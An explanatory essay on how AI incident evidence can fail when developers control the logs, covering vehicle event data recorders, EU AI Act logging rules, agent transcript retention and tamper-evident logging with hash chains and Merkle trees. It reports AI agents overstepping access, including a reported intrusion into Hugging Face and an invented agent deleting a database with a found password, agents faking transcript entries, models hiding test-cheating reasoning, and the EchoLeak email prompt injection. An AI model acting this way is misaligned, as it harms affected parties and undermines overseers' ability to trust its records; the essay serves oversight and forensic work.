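# Keeping incident evidence trustworthy when the AI developer controls the logs

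## When the party under investigation holds the evidence

When an AI system causes harm, investigators reconstruct what happened mainly from records that computers made at the time. The developer, the company that builds and runs the system, holds most of these records. For an automated vehicle, this is the manufacturer or the fleet operator. The developer therefore supplies much of the evidence in an inquiry into its own conduct, and courts, regulators and injured parties have to decide how far to rely on that evidence.

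In several real cases, the party under investigation held the evidence. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, the parties fought over crash data recovered from the car. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, was investigated over the gap between what its vehicle recorded of a 2023 crash and what the company reported. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that outsiders at first knew "remarkably little" about the event.

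### The records and who holds them

The basic record is the log, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as a record of events in an organisation's systems and networks. NIST also specifies, in its entry for *audit log*, that the record is chronological. For an AI system, the events that matter are its inputs, outputs and actions. Telemetry is data that a deployed system sends back to its developer while running or after an event, such as the camera footage a car uploads after a collision. Raw records are logs and telemetry as first stored, before anyone selects, summarises or redacts them.

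An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself using software tools. The log of one run, called a transcript, contains the agent's instructions, its reasoning text, its tool calls (the commands it issues to other software) and the results. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, would also include the web pages and other outside material the model read, and the inputs and outputs of the software that surrounds the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends recording the plans an agent rejected.

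Cars carry a much narrower instrument, the event data recorder. Vehicle rules from NHTSA (2023), the US federal road-safety regulator, define it as a device or function that stores measurements such as speed just before or during a crash, for later retrieval. The definition excludes audio and video. The recorder at least stays in the car, which makes it an exception to the usual pattern of custody.

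An agent usually runs on its developer's servers, so the developer has the whole transcript, while an outsider has only what the agent did to the outsider's machines. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm using the assistant can collect prompts, logs and tool calls. The company that supplies the model can also examine its internals and training data, and it traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The regulator starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the firm chooses to provide, and reaches a low-confidence conclusion about the same event. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence that could best explain an incident is often the hardest to reach for the party it first affected.

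### An invented incident

Suppose that one night a developer assigns an agent to repair a customer's broken data feed. The feed draws on a server owned by a freight company that has no contract with the developer and has never heard of the agent. At 02:10 the agent logs in to that server with a password it found in an old file, and by 02:25 the company's booking database is gone.

The freight company's own server log shows a login from an unfamiliar network address, followed by a deletion. This log is a counterpart record, meaning a record of the same event kept by someone other than the developer. It doesn't show why the agent was there. The company wants to know whose system logged in and whether anyone copied customer data before the database was deleted. The developer has the transcript and wants to know why the agent used the password and whether other agents are doing the same. The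 regulator has a letter from each company and wants to know whether the developer's letter is accurate.

### Six ways the evidence can fail

The record of that night can fail all of them in six ways, and the table gives an example of how each party could cause each failure.

| Failure | Developer | Employee acting alone | Intruder | The AI system itself | Does it need bad faith? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
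| Nobody recorded the event | Logs commands but not the files the agent read | Switches logging off to fix a fault | Enters by a route no log covers | Acts outside the logged route | No |
| The entry was false from the start | Runs a server with a wrong clock | Enters a false approval | Feeds invented events to the log | Fakes the result of a command | No |
| The record changed later | Updates the agent before anyone copies its settings | Edits a line to hide a mistake | Rewrites traces of the break-in | Edits a log file within its reach | For a deliberate edit, yes; otherwise no |
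| The record no longer exists | Deletes old logs on schedule | Wipes a disk for reuse | Deletes the logs on the way out | Triggers a reset that erases recent entries | No |
| The holder withheld it or described it selectively | Sends a summary without the password | Keeps a finding from managers | Locks the logs and demands a ransom | Leaves the deletion out of its own report | Often, but privacy can also be the reason |
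| Someone misread it | Mistakes a symptom for the cause | Confuses two agents' runs | Plants a misleading clue | Summarises a transcript wrongly | No |

None of the six always requires a liar. Safeguards aimed only at dishonest developers would leave a good deal of the table untouched.

In the freight case, the most likely gap is in the record of what the agent read. A language model works from its context window, the text available to it when it acts, including any file it has just opened. If the developer's log kept each command but not the contents of the old file, nobody could later show whether someone had planted an instruction there. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the context window among the most short-lived evidence an AI system produces, because it is usually lost when the request ends unless the software saves it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting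 for agents, similarly notes that manipulated context may exist only before or during the agent's run.

A developer can have legitimate reasons for not saving evidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points to the loss of privacy when developers log what users type, and Ezell and colleagues describe agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic, by default, store no data for approved customers. Vehicle recorders have also saved too little evidence. The 2006 federal standard called for five seconds of data before a crash at two readings a second, or about ten readings of each measurement. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), later research found that five seconds was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvres in crashes at intersections or where a car leaves the road.

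A false entry is harder to notice than a missing one. The agent in the example might have tampered with the software that reports results, so that the transcript shows a harmless backup command where the real command deleted a database. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reports that agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had faked entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. The investigators saw only small-scale fakery, though they could not rule out having missed subtler cases. Even in an accurate transcript, a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action, as Ezell and colleagues note. A line such as "this is only a test server" is therefore good evidence of what the model wrote but weaker evidence of why it acted.

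After an incident, someone can alter the evidence deliberately, as when the engineer who gave the agent too many permissions removes the log line that shows it. Evidence can also change because nobody preserved it. Agents draw on stores of documents that people keep updating, and the developer may replace the model. In the financial case of Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the regulator learns that the supplier has already updated the model, so any test the regulator now runs examines a different system from the one that did the harm. A developer that patches its agent the morning after the freight incident has behaved responsibly, but it has also altered the evidence unless it kept a copy of the old version.

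Evidence is often lost because the developer's retention period ends before anyone asks for it. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Under a similar policy, a freight company that needed 34 days to trace the login would write to the developer four days too late. Outsiders can also destroy records. An engineering group warned in a comment to NHTSA that third parties could delete crash data through a car's diagnostic port.

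A lost log also limits what anyone can infer from a missing record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm whose policy requires a person to approve certain emails before its agent sends them. The server that stores approvals has lost an hour of its log in a storage migration, and one email from that hour has no approval on file. Reporting a violation would be an error, because someone may have approved the email and the record of that approval may have been lost.

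A developer that withholds evidence leaves the record intact but keeps it from the people who need it. It might tell the regulator in a letter that an agent "lost a remote database during maintenance", which is defensible word by word but omits the password. Developers can have honest reasons to withhold material, since transcripts contain personal data and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in incident reports and giving fuller ones to investigators who ask. They also observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction is cautious or self-serving.

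Even a sound record that reaches the right people can mislead them. If the freight company's server uses local time and the developer's uses universal time, a hurried reader could place the deletion before the login and blame a night-shift technician. Such errors are more likely when there is more to read. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

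Investigators can make the same mistake at a physical scene. In April 2021, a Tesla crashed and burned in Spring, Texas, killing the two men in it. Shepardson and Jin reported for Reuters that local police said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB (2021), the federal board that investigates transport accidents, examined the steering wheel and data from the car's event data recorder and found that both front seats were occupied when the car crashed. The driver had apparently moved to the back seat afterwards, according to Fortune (2023).

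### Five properties of a record

Five properties of a record need separate checks, though people often call a record "reliable" after checking only one. Integrity means that nobody has altered the record since it was stored. Authenticity means that the record is what it purports to be, for instance this agent's log from this run. Completeness means that the record contains every event it should. Availability means that the people entitled to the record can obtain and read it. Accuracy of interpretation, which also depends on the reader, means that the entries support the conclusion the reader draws from them.

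Zhao imagines a case in which a record has integrity but is incomplete. A firm supplies its agent's log with a valid cryptographic signature. The log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the firm's mail gateway, a separate machine that all outgoing mail must pass through, recorded four such emails from the same account. Perhaps the agent sent the fourth by a route the log did not cover, the log dropped an entry, or a person was using the account. Any of these could happen without anyone altering the log, and checking its three entries would not reveal the fourth email. Financial auditors have long tested separately for occurrence (whether the recorded events happened) and completeness (whether every event was recorded in the books).

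None of the five properties guarantees that an entry is true. If the developer's clock ran an hour slow on the night of the freight incident, the transcript could be unaltered, genuine, complete and open to the regulator, but every timestamp in it would be wrong. A careful reader might find the error by comparing the transcript with the freight company's log, but not from the transcript alone.

### What an innocent developer gains

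Suppose the agent deleted the database but copied nothing, and copying is what worries the freight company most. The transcript shows no copying, and the developer would like that to settle the matter.

A log controlled by the developer cannot establish on its own that an agent did not copy data. Zhao makes an assumption that is fairly generous to the developer, that the log may omit events but never invents them. Suppose that in one possible history the agent copied nothing, and in another it copied the customer list but the log omitted this. The log is identical in both, so any rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Nothing was copied" would be wrong in the second history and "something was copied" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that never errs must return "undecidable". Signing the log does not help, because a signature covers only the entries that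 exist.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell an honest developer with a complete log from a dishonest one with a trimmed log. A record that the developer does not write can distinguish them. If the freight company's network provider keeps a full record of traffic leaving the server, and that record shows no transfer before the deletion, the developer has evidence beyond its own word that no copy was made. The burden remains uneven because one authenticated entry showing a copy would disprove the developer's claim, while supporting the claim requires outside records that would have captured any copying.

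The evidence favoured Tesla after the crash in Spring, Texas. The early police account had raised questions about Autopilot, the company's partially automated driving system. Shepardson and Jin reported that the National Transportation Safety Board's review of the data found no use of Autopilot at any time while the driver had owned the car. Fortune reported that the board also determined Autopilot could not have operated on that street because the street had no lane lines. Anyone could inspect the street, so that part of Tesla's defence did not depend on the company's word.

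The gain does not make developers volunteer information. Arnold and Llerena argue that while reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will draw more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Before an incident, a developer cannot know whether its records will clear it, and it has some reason to want records that others would believe. Afterwards, it can read the records before deciding how helpful to be.

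## Deciding in advance what must be recorded

An investigator can read only what somebody arranged to record before the incident. Whoever sets up the recorder must choose the trigger (the condition that makes it save data), the data elements (what it saves), the sampling rate (how often it measures each element), and the time window (how far the saved data reach before and after the trigger). They must also choose storage that will survive the incident and a retention period (how long the data stay there afterwards). In the freight case, whether to log the contents of files was a choice of data elements.

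Carmakers and regulators have argued over these choices in public for twenty years, sometimes down to the byte.

### Twenty seconds before a crash

Part 563 of the US federal vehicle rules sets minimum standards for event data recorders in light vehicles. It does not require manufacturers to fit one, but NHTSA estimated that 99.5 per cent of light vehicles from model year 2021 had a recorder that met the standard.

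The recorder measures continuously and keeps its readings in a temporary buffer, where new readings replace old ones. When an event occurs, it copies the buffer into permanent memory, using power from a capacitor in case the crash has cut off the battery. An event occurs when an air bag or similar one-use restraint fires, or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The recorder must lock the data against overwriting after an air bag deployment, but data from milder events can be overwritten.

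Collisions with heavy objects are more likely to meet a threshold like this. Suppose a car weighing 1,800 kg hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and carries the person along. By conservation of momentum, the car slows by only about 2 km/h, so a fatal collision could leave no record. Some commenters on NHTSA's proposal asked for a trigger that would cover crashes with vulnerable road users.

The standard lists 15 elements that every recorder must store. They include speed, throttle, whether the brake was on, the driver's seat belt, the timing of the front air bags and the change in velocity during the crash. The standard covers steering and stability control only if the manufacturer chooses to record them. One of the 15 is a yes-or-no entry for whether the recorder finished writing the file. The EU's recorder rules, published on EUR-Lex, also require the recorder to note when a sensor has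 failed, so that an investigator does not mistake a sensor failure for normal driving.

In December 2024 NHTSA extended the pre-crash window from five seconds to 20 and raised the sampling rate from two readings a second to 10, which takes each affected measurement from 11 readings to 201. The agency relied on a study by Virginia Tech researchers, who found in recorder data from real crashes that the old window had missed the start of the driver's steering in 80 per cent of rear-end crashes, 64 per cent of intersection crashes and 88 per cent of crashes where the car left the road. Using data from instrumented cars in ordinary driving, they also found that 20 seconds would capture the driver's actions in 90 per cent of cases. Without intersections, 12.3 seconds would have been enough. At two readings a second, a driver can also press and release the brake between readings, which is less likely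 at the higher rate.

Industry disputed both the need for the added seconds and the amount of memory they would take. SAE, an engineering society, argued that the added seconds would almost always show a car driving steadily. General Motors already recorded eight seconds and thought that was more than enough. It calculated that each event would need 8,260 bytes of memory instead of about 720, while NHTSA put the increase at 1,330 bytes. The figures differ mainly because General Motors counted all 46 of its pre-crash elements, while the rule extends the recording time for only seven. SAE also warned that a test of the full 20 seconds would need a crash facility over 985 feet long. NHTSA replied that the car could idle before it accelerated.

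The stronger objection concerns redesign, because the recorder usually shares a processor, memory and reserve power with the air bag controller. NHTSA estimated that a larger capacitor would cost only two cents more, but suppliers pointed out that larger capacitors can change the circuit board, its housing and the space it needs in the car, and may require new crash tests. Because the standard applies only to cars that have recorders, manufacturers could also threaten to switch them off.

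The rule was due to apply to most manufacturers from September 2027. In May 2026 NHTSA delayed it and added a phase-in, which it had rejected in 2024 because it found no compelling reasons for one. A quarter of a manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from 1 September 2028, half from 2029, three quarters from 2030 and all of them from 1 September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers and altered vehicles. Some cars built in August 2031 may therefore still lawfully record only five seconds. The agency estimated that the change would save the industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that full compliance would come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set.

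### Recording who was driving

Even in the extended record, none of the 15 required elements identifies whether a person or software was in control in a crash involving automated driving. The standard lets a manufacturer record either the accelerator pedal or the engine throttle, and NHTSA acknowledges that the two do not always correspond. A throttle reading shows the throttle's position but not whether a driver or a computer set it.

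The National Transportation Safety Board told NHTSA that fully understanding crashes involving driver-assistance systems would take more data than the rule requires. NHTSA agreed that more elements might help, but left them out because Congress had asked it only how long recorders should record. Manufacturers can add such data voluntarily, but they then decide what to store, and investigators may have to rely on telemetry the company collected for its own purposes.

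UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists while the driver remains available to take over. The text published by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, requires each car with such a system to have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The DSSAD adds an entry whenever the lane keeping system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. Where there are several possible reasons for an event, the entry gives the reason, for instance that the driver turned the wheel or had unbuckled the seat belt. Each entry also has a date and time, and the software version must be identifiable.

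A log might show that the system switched on at 17:02:11. At 17:40:05 it asked the driver to take over because it could no longer detect that the driver was available. At 17:40:16 it began to bring the car to a safe stop, and at 17:40:19 the crash triggered the event data recorder. From these four entries, an investigator can tell that software was driving and that the driver had 14 seconds' warning. If the log also showed that the driver overrode the system by steering at 17:40:18, the dispute over fault would be quite different.

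The record gives times only in whole seconds, accurate to within one second. Entries with the same timestamp must show their order but need not show the gap between them. A driver who grabbed the wheel 0.9 seconds before impact could therefore leave the same record as one who grabbed it 0.1 seconds before, although a car at 100 km/h travels 22 metres in those 0.8 seconds.

The driver can activate automated driving only if the DSSAD is operational, which gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep the recorder working. The regulation envisages storage for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use, after which the oldest are overwritten first. Investigators can read the data through the car's standard diagnostic port. The regulation requires "adequate protection against manipulation" but doesn't name a method, so manufacturers can decide whether to use hashes to reveal later changes.

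A list of control changes does not explain why the software drove as it did. In June 2026 UN members adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, listed as number 185 by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. It also requires a data storage system, according to UN News (2026). A UN official expected it to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs adds continuous measurements around a collision, including the car's motion and sensor information. According to a proposal listed on the same site, the expert group on recorders also agreed to make images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it.

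The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement under which countries accept one another's approvals of such vehicles. China has its own mandatory standard for automated-driving recorders, GB 44497-2024, which took effect at the start of 2026.

The UN's working party on automated vehicles agreed that DSSAD data could serve several purposes, including determining liability, but that liability was not the primary goal, according to a report on GlobalAutoRegs. That may explain the whole-second timestamps, which are precise enough to monitor a fleet but can be too coarse to divide blame between a driver and a manufacturer.

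### What investigators of an agent incident need

A car can discard everything older than 20 seconds because a crash is usually obvious when it happens, but an incident involving an agent may not be. The command that deleted the freight company's database would look much like thousands of legitimate commands, and the company might need weeks to trace it. The developer therefore has to record every run and keep the records until someone has had a fair chance to notice harm.

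Ezell and colleagues derive their list of records from the possible causes of an incident. An agent may fail because of how its developer built it, because of the circumstances it met, or because of an error in handling the task, such as overlooking an input. User prompts mainly help identify the circumstances. The model's reasoning text and actions, along with timestamps and identifiers, are relevant to all three causes.

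They want an activity log for each component, since an agent is usually several programs working together. These include the model, the code that assembles its prompts and passes on its commands, the filters that check inputs and outputs, and sometimes another model that judges the first. If the freight agent had a filter to block logins to unfamiliar servers, the filter's log could show whether it approved the login or never received it. These logs matter more as developers hand supervision to software. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations.

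The log also needs to include the model's complete inputs so that investigators can find the cause of an incident and rerun it. These inputs include the system prompt, standing instructions that the developer supplies and users often cannot see. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a change to the system prompt. An investigator who had only the users' messages might have looked for the cause in the training data.

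System documentation covers the exact version of the model and its software, settings such as the random seed, and a log of what the developer changed between versions. OpenAI needed this information to investigate why an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even with full access, the company only tentatively suggested that several changes that had looked beneficial individually had caused the problem in combination. An outsider without the change log could hardly have formed that hypothesis.

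The remaining category is information about the agent's tools. Investigators need to know what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent gained access, what errors occurred, and what state the tool was in before, during and after its use. In the freight case, this information would show whether the customer had issued the password to the agent or the agent had found it in an old file. Some tool information never reaches the activity log. Ezell and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent whose log consists of page snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

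They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories showed that the software around the model had failed to stop the malicious input or the harmful output, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two explanations call for different repairs, and without the logs an outsider can't judge whether Microsoft's patch addressed the right one. The case is a good argument for fuller records, but it can't show how much they would have helped, since nobody outside Microsoft had them to analyze.

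### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and those that are safety components of certain regulated products.

Article 12 defines the events to be logged mostly by purpose. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the business that uses the system monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has wide discretion. It might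 log each recommendation a hiring system makes but not the text the model read, and argue that this meets the purpose.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the provider's control. Article 26 places a parallel duty on the organisation that uses the system.

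Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 requires a log to show whether it has been changed. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but that offers little protection against a provider that edits its own log.

These duties are not yet in force. They were to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025. A detailed standard would matter a good deal because Article 12 leaves so much open.

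Frontier models mostly fall outside both articles. A general-purpose model is subject to them only as part of a high-risk system, and repairing a data feed is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which cover documentation, the reporting of serious incidents for the most capable models, and regulators' powers to request information. None of those rules requires developers to keep the transcript of an agent's run for at least six months. Even with every provision in force, the developer in the freight case could probably have deleted its transcript after 30 days.

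### Hard cases

Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want zero data retention, under which a developer stores none of their data by default. Ezell and colleagues concede that a fuller investigation may then be impossible. They suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. Article 19 does not require a developer to keep logs it does not have, but a customer running a high-risk system would still have to keep the logs under its own control.

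The developer cannot edit a log that the customer keeps. But the customer may have its own reasons to distort the record, for example if its employee left an old password where the agent could find it. A developer could offer zero retention only to customers who agree to keep complete logs themselves for a fixed period. That would preserve most of the evidence without giving the developer a copy.

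Models that a company uses only internally pose a different problem, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, apart from testing in real-world conditions. METR could examine the transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI still had them, when Article 12 did not yet bind anyone. The case for complete logging is strongest for internal models. Their tests involve fewer customer secrets, so logging everything is less of a threat to privacy, and no customer has another copy of the logs if the developer deletes its own.

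Reasoning text can be lost even when the rest of the transcript survives. Some developers give customers only a summary of it, so the original exists only on the developer's servers. Rerunning the model will not reliably reproduce it. By using the same version, inputs and settings, an investigator may learn what the model tends to write in that situation, but this is weaker evidence than what it wrote during the incident.

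A model's reasoning text is often worth keeping, even though it may not reflect the process behind an action. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on tests before they did it. The same research found that penalising a model for such reasoning during training can lead it to hide the behaviour. An investigator therefore needs the training records too, since innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence if the developer trained the model to avoid incriminating statements. Article 12 does not mention reasoning text, and a provider could argue that a passage of reasoning is not an "event".

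### Privacy and the cost of storage

Complete logs are a privacy risk because thieves will want them and a court may order a developer to keep chats it had promised to delete. Vehicle recorders raised similar worries, though they store far less data. The US Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the recorder's data the property of the vehicle's owner and restricts who may retrieve it. UN Regulation 157 lets countries require that a readout from the automated-driving recorder (DSSAD), when retrieved with the crash data, omit dates and clock times and give only the time between each entry and the crash, which is usually what an investigator needs.

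Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete agent logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation becomes necessary. They would also keep logs longer from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions, has access to users' accounts or reads weapons-related material. This tiered approach keeps the most revealing data only briefly unless there is a specific reason to hold them longer.

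Storing compressed transcripts of every agent run would take roughly 2 terabytes a day for a developer that handles 10 million runs a day. This assumes that an average run involves 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At four bytes a token, with each passage stored once, a transcript takes 0.8 megabytes, or 0.2 after compression. Assume too that the developer keeps a 10-kilobyte index entry for every run, with its times, software versions, tools and the network addresses it contacted, and that storage costs $20 per terabyte per month.

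| What the developer keeps | Retention | Volume held | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts of all runs | 30 days | 60 TB | $1,200 |
| Full transcripts of the riskiest 1 per cent | 2 years | 15 TB | $300 |
| Index entries for all runs | 2 years | 73 TB | $1,460 |
| All three tiers together | | 148 TB | about $3,000 |
| For comparison, full transcripts of all runs | 2 years | 1,460 TB | about $29,000 |

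Backups, security and staff would multiply these figures, but storage cost is still a poor reason for a large developer to delete text evidence. If every run also produced 100 screenshots of half a megabyte each, however, storing them would cost about $300,000 a month if they were kept for 30 days and about $7.3 million a month if they were kept for two years. A developer might reasonably keep screenshots only for the riskier runs.

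Privacy is thus the better argument for tiers, and the freight case shows what information would be lost under them. Suppose the company writes to the developer on day 34. The full transcript is gone, but the index entry still shows that one of the developer's agents contacted the company's server at 02:10. That is enough to establish whose system logged in, but not why the agent used the password or what it read beforehand.

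How the developer picks the riskiest 1 per cent of runs determines whether the full transcript survives. If it keeps only runs that set off an alarm, it will lose the incidents its alarms were not designed to catch, just as a car's recorder can miss a collision with a pedestrian. Choosing runs by what the agent was able to do is safer. For example, the developer knew before the run began that the freight agent could log in to servers and delete data.

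## Tamper-evident logs and how they reveal later changes

Suppose the developer in the freight case kept the full transcript, and a regulator reads it a year later. An ordinary text file keeps no reliable record of its earlier versions, and whoever controls the server can reset the file's last-modified date. The regulator can't tell whether this is the transcript the developer stored on the night.

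Cryptography can make a company's changes to files on its own machines detectable, though it cannot prevent them. Detection requires someone outside the company to hold a small piece of data from before the change.

### Hash chains

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one character changes about half of the output's bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

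A keeper could hash every entry separately, but an outsider would then have to hold as many hashes as there are entries. A hash chain reduces them to one. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of agent runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || entry_i)

H is the hash function, || means "joined end to end", and h_0 is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. The freight agent's log might contain eight entries:

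1. Received the task of repairing the data feed
2. Opened an old file
3. Found a password in the file
4. Logged in to the freight company's server
5. Listed the databases
6. Ran a delete command
7. Received confirmation of the deletion
8. Reported the task complete

The log head is h_8. Suppose someone later changes entry 3 to "Received a password from the customer". This changes h_3, which is part of the input to h_4, so h_4 changes too, and so on down to h_8. Only h_1 and h_2 stay the same. Anyone who kept the original h_8 can recompute the chain from the altered entries and see that the result doesn't match.

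*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) reports the same test on a chain of ten steps, each covering the state of a small model during training. Adding 0.01 to the model's weights at step 3 changed all eight hashes from that step onwards. The checker needed only the last hash to detect the change.

The comparison works only if the person who changed entry 3 could not also replace the old h_8. A developer that controls the whole log can recompute and replace h_3 to h_8 in well under a second, and the altered log will pass every internal check. A digital signature on the head does not help, because the developer holds the signing key and can sign the new head too. The chain therefore cannot reveal the developer's changes until someone outside the company has a copy of a log head. Emailing h_8 to the regulator would be enough. To hide a later change to these entries,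 the developer would have to find a different log with the same head, which would mean breaking the hash function.

Published detection rates for hash chains depend on whether the attacker also recomputes the hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a logging system for AI agents by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. With a hash chain alone, the checker caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed the final entry because no later entry could expose the change. These attacks left the later hashes unchanged. When the attacker instead built a second log with its own valid hashes, the chain caught none of the ten attempts, and the system detected them only by comparing the second log with chain heads already published elsewhere. A developer rewriting its own log would use this second method, so the relevant detection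 rate for a chain kept entirely in-house is zero.

### Forward integrity

A machine can't always send out its log heads immediately. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) considered a machine that keeps a log, contacts a trusted computer only occasionally, and might be compromised between contacts. They wanted to protect the entries written before the attack.

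Their method uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. As they describe it in an earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the machine starts with a key A_0 and sends a copy to the trusted computer. For each entry it updates a hash chain and computes a tag on the result with the current key. It then derives the next key and irretrievably erases the old one:

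tag_j = MAC(A_j, h_j), then A_(j+1) = H(A_j)

A hash function cannot be reversed, so an intruder who takes over after entry 5 finds A_6 in memory but cannot use it to recover A_3 and produce a valid tag for a rewritten entry 3. The intruder can still delete entries, but the trusted computer can derive every key from A_0 and will notice the damage when the two machines are next in contact. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward integrity. Bellare and Yee, who first defined it, developed the theory of such evolving keys in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001).

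The protection covers only entries made before the break-in, because afterwards the intruder can make the machine record anything. Cryptography also cannot stop an intruder from deleting the log. To guard against deletion, Schneier and Kelsey recommend a physical record, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They note that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

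Forward integrity works against several of the culprits in the freight case. An outside intruder, an employee who gets into the logging machine at midnight, or an agent that gains write access to its own log at 02:20 could not rewrite the login at 02:10 without detection. But if the developer generated A_0 and kept a copy, it can derive every later key, change entry 3 and compute valid tags for the whole log. The method depends on erasing old keys, and an outsider can't observe whether a company has erased every copy of a key.

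Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, therefore treat the log's keeper as untrustworthy from the first entry, dropping the assumption that it starts out honest. They require it to keep proving that it has not changed earlier entries.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

With a hash chain, those proofs become very long. To show that an entry belongs under a given head, the keeper must supply a hash for every later entry so that the auditor can recompute the chain to the end. Crosby and Wallach calculate that in a log of 80 million events, this would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. Their structure, the history tree, needs about 3 kilobytes.

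The history tree is a version of the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs:

```
                  R8
            /            \
        N14                N58
       /    \             /    \
    N12      N34       N56      N78
    /  \     /  \      /  \     /  \
  L1   L2  L3   L4   L5   L6  L7   L8
```

Each leaf is the hash of one entry, L_i = H(0 || entry_i), and each node above is the hash of the two below it, H(1 || left || right). The prefixes 0 and 1 stop anyone from presenting an upper node as an entry. The top hash, R8, is the log head.

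An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 3, the developer sends the entry and the hashes L4, N12 and N58. The auditor hashes the entry to get L3, combines L3 with L4 to get N34, combines N12 with N34 to get N14, and combines N14 with N58 to get R8. If the result matches the head the auditor already holds, entry 3 was in the log when the developer issued that head.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 2^30 entries, a little over a billion, the proof needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. The proof also doesn't reveal the other entries, so the freight company could check the login to its own server without reading anything about the developer's customer.

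A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose the auditor received a head R6 after the sixth entry and now receives R8. The developer sends N14, N56 and N78. The auditor combines N14 with N56, which should give R6. It then combines N56 with N78 to get N58, and N14 with N58, which should give R8. If both results match, the first six entries are the same in both versions. Had the developer changed entry 3 in the meantime, N14 would be different, and no single value for it would produce both the old head and the new one. (Certificate Transparency, a public logging system for the web, arranges incomplete trees this way. The history tree fills the empty places slightly differently.)

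Auditors do not have to check every entry, because the hashes also commit the keeper to the entries that auditors skip, but they do have to make some checks. Crosby and Wallach point out that if a keeper knows nobody will ever check a particular head, it can freely tamper with everything beneath it. Random checks are enough to make repeated tampering very risky. Crosby and Wallach also have to assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

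### Two auditors, two logs

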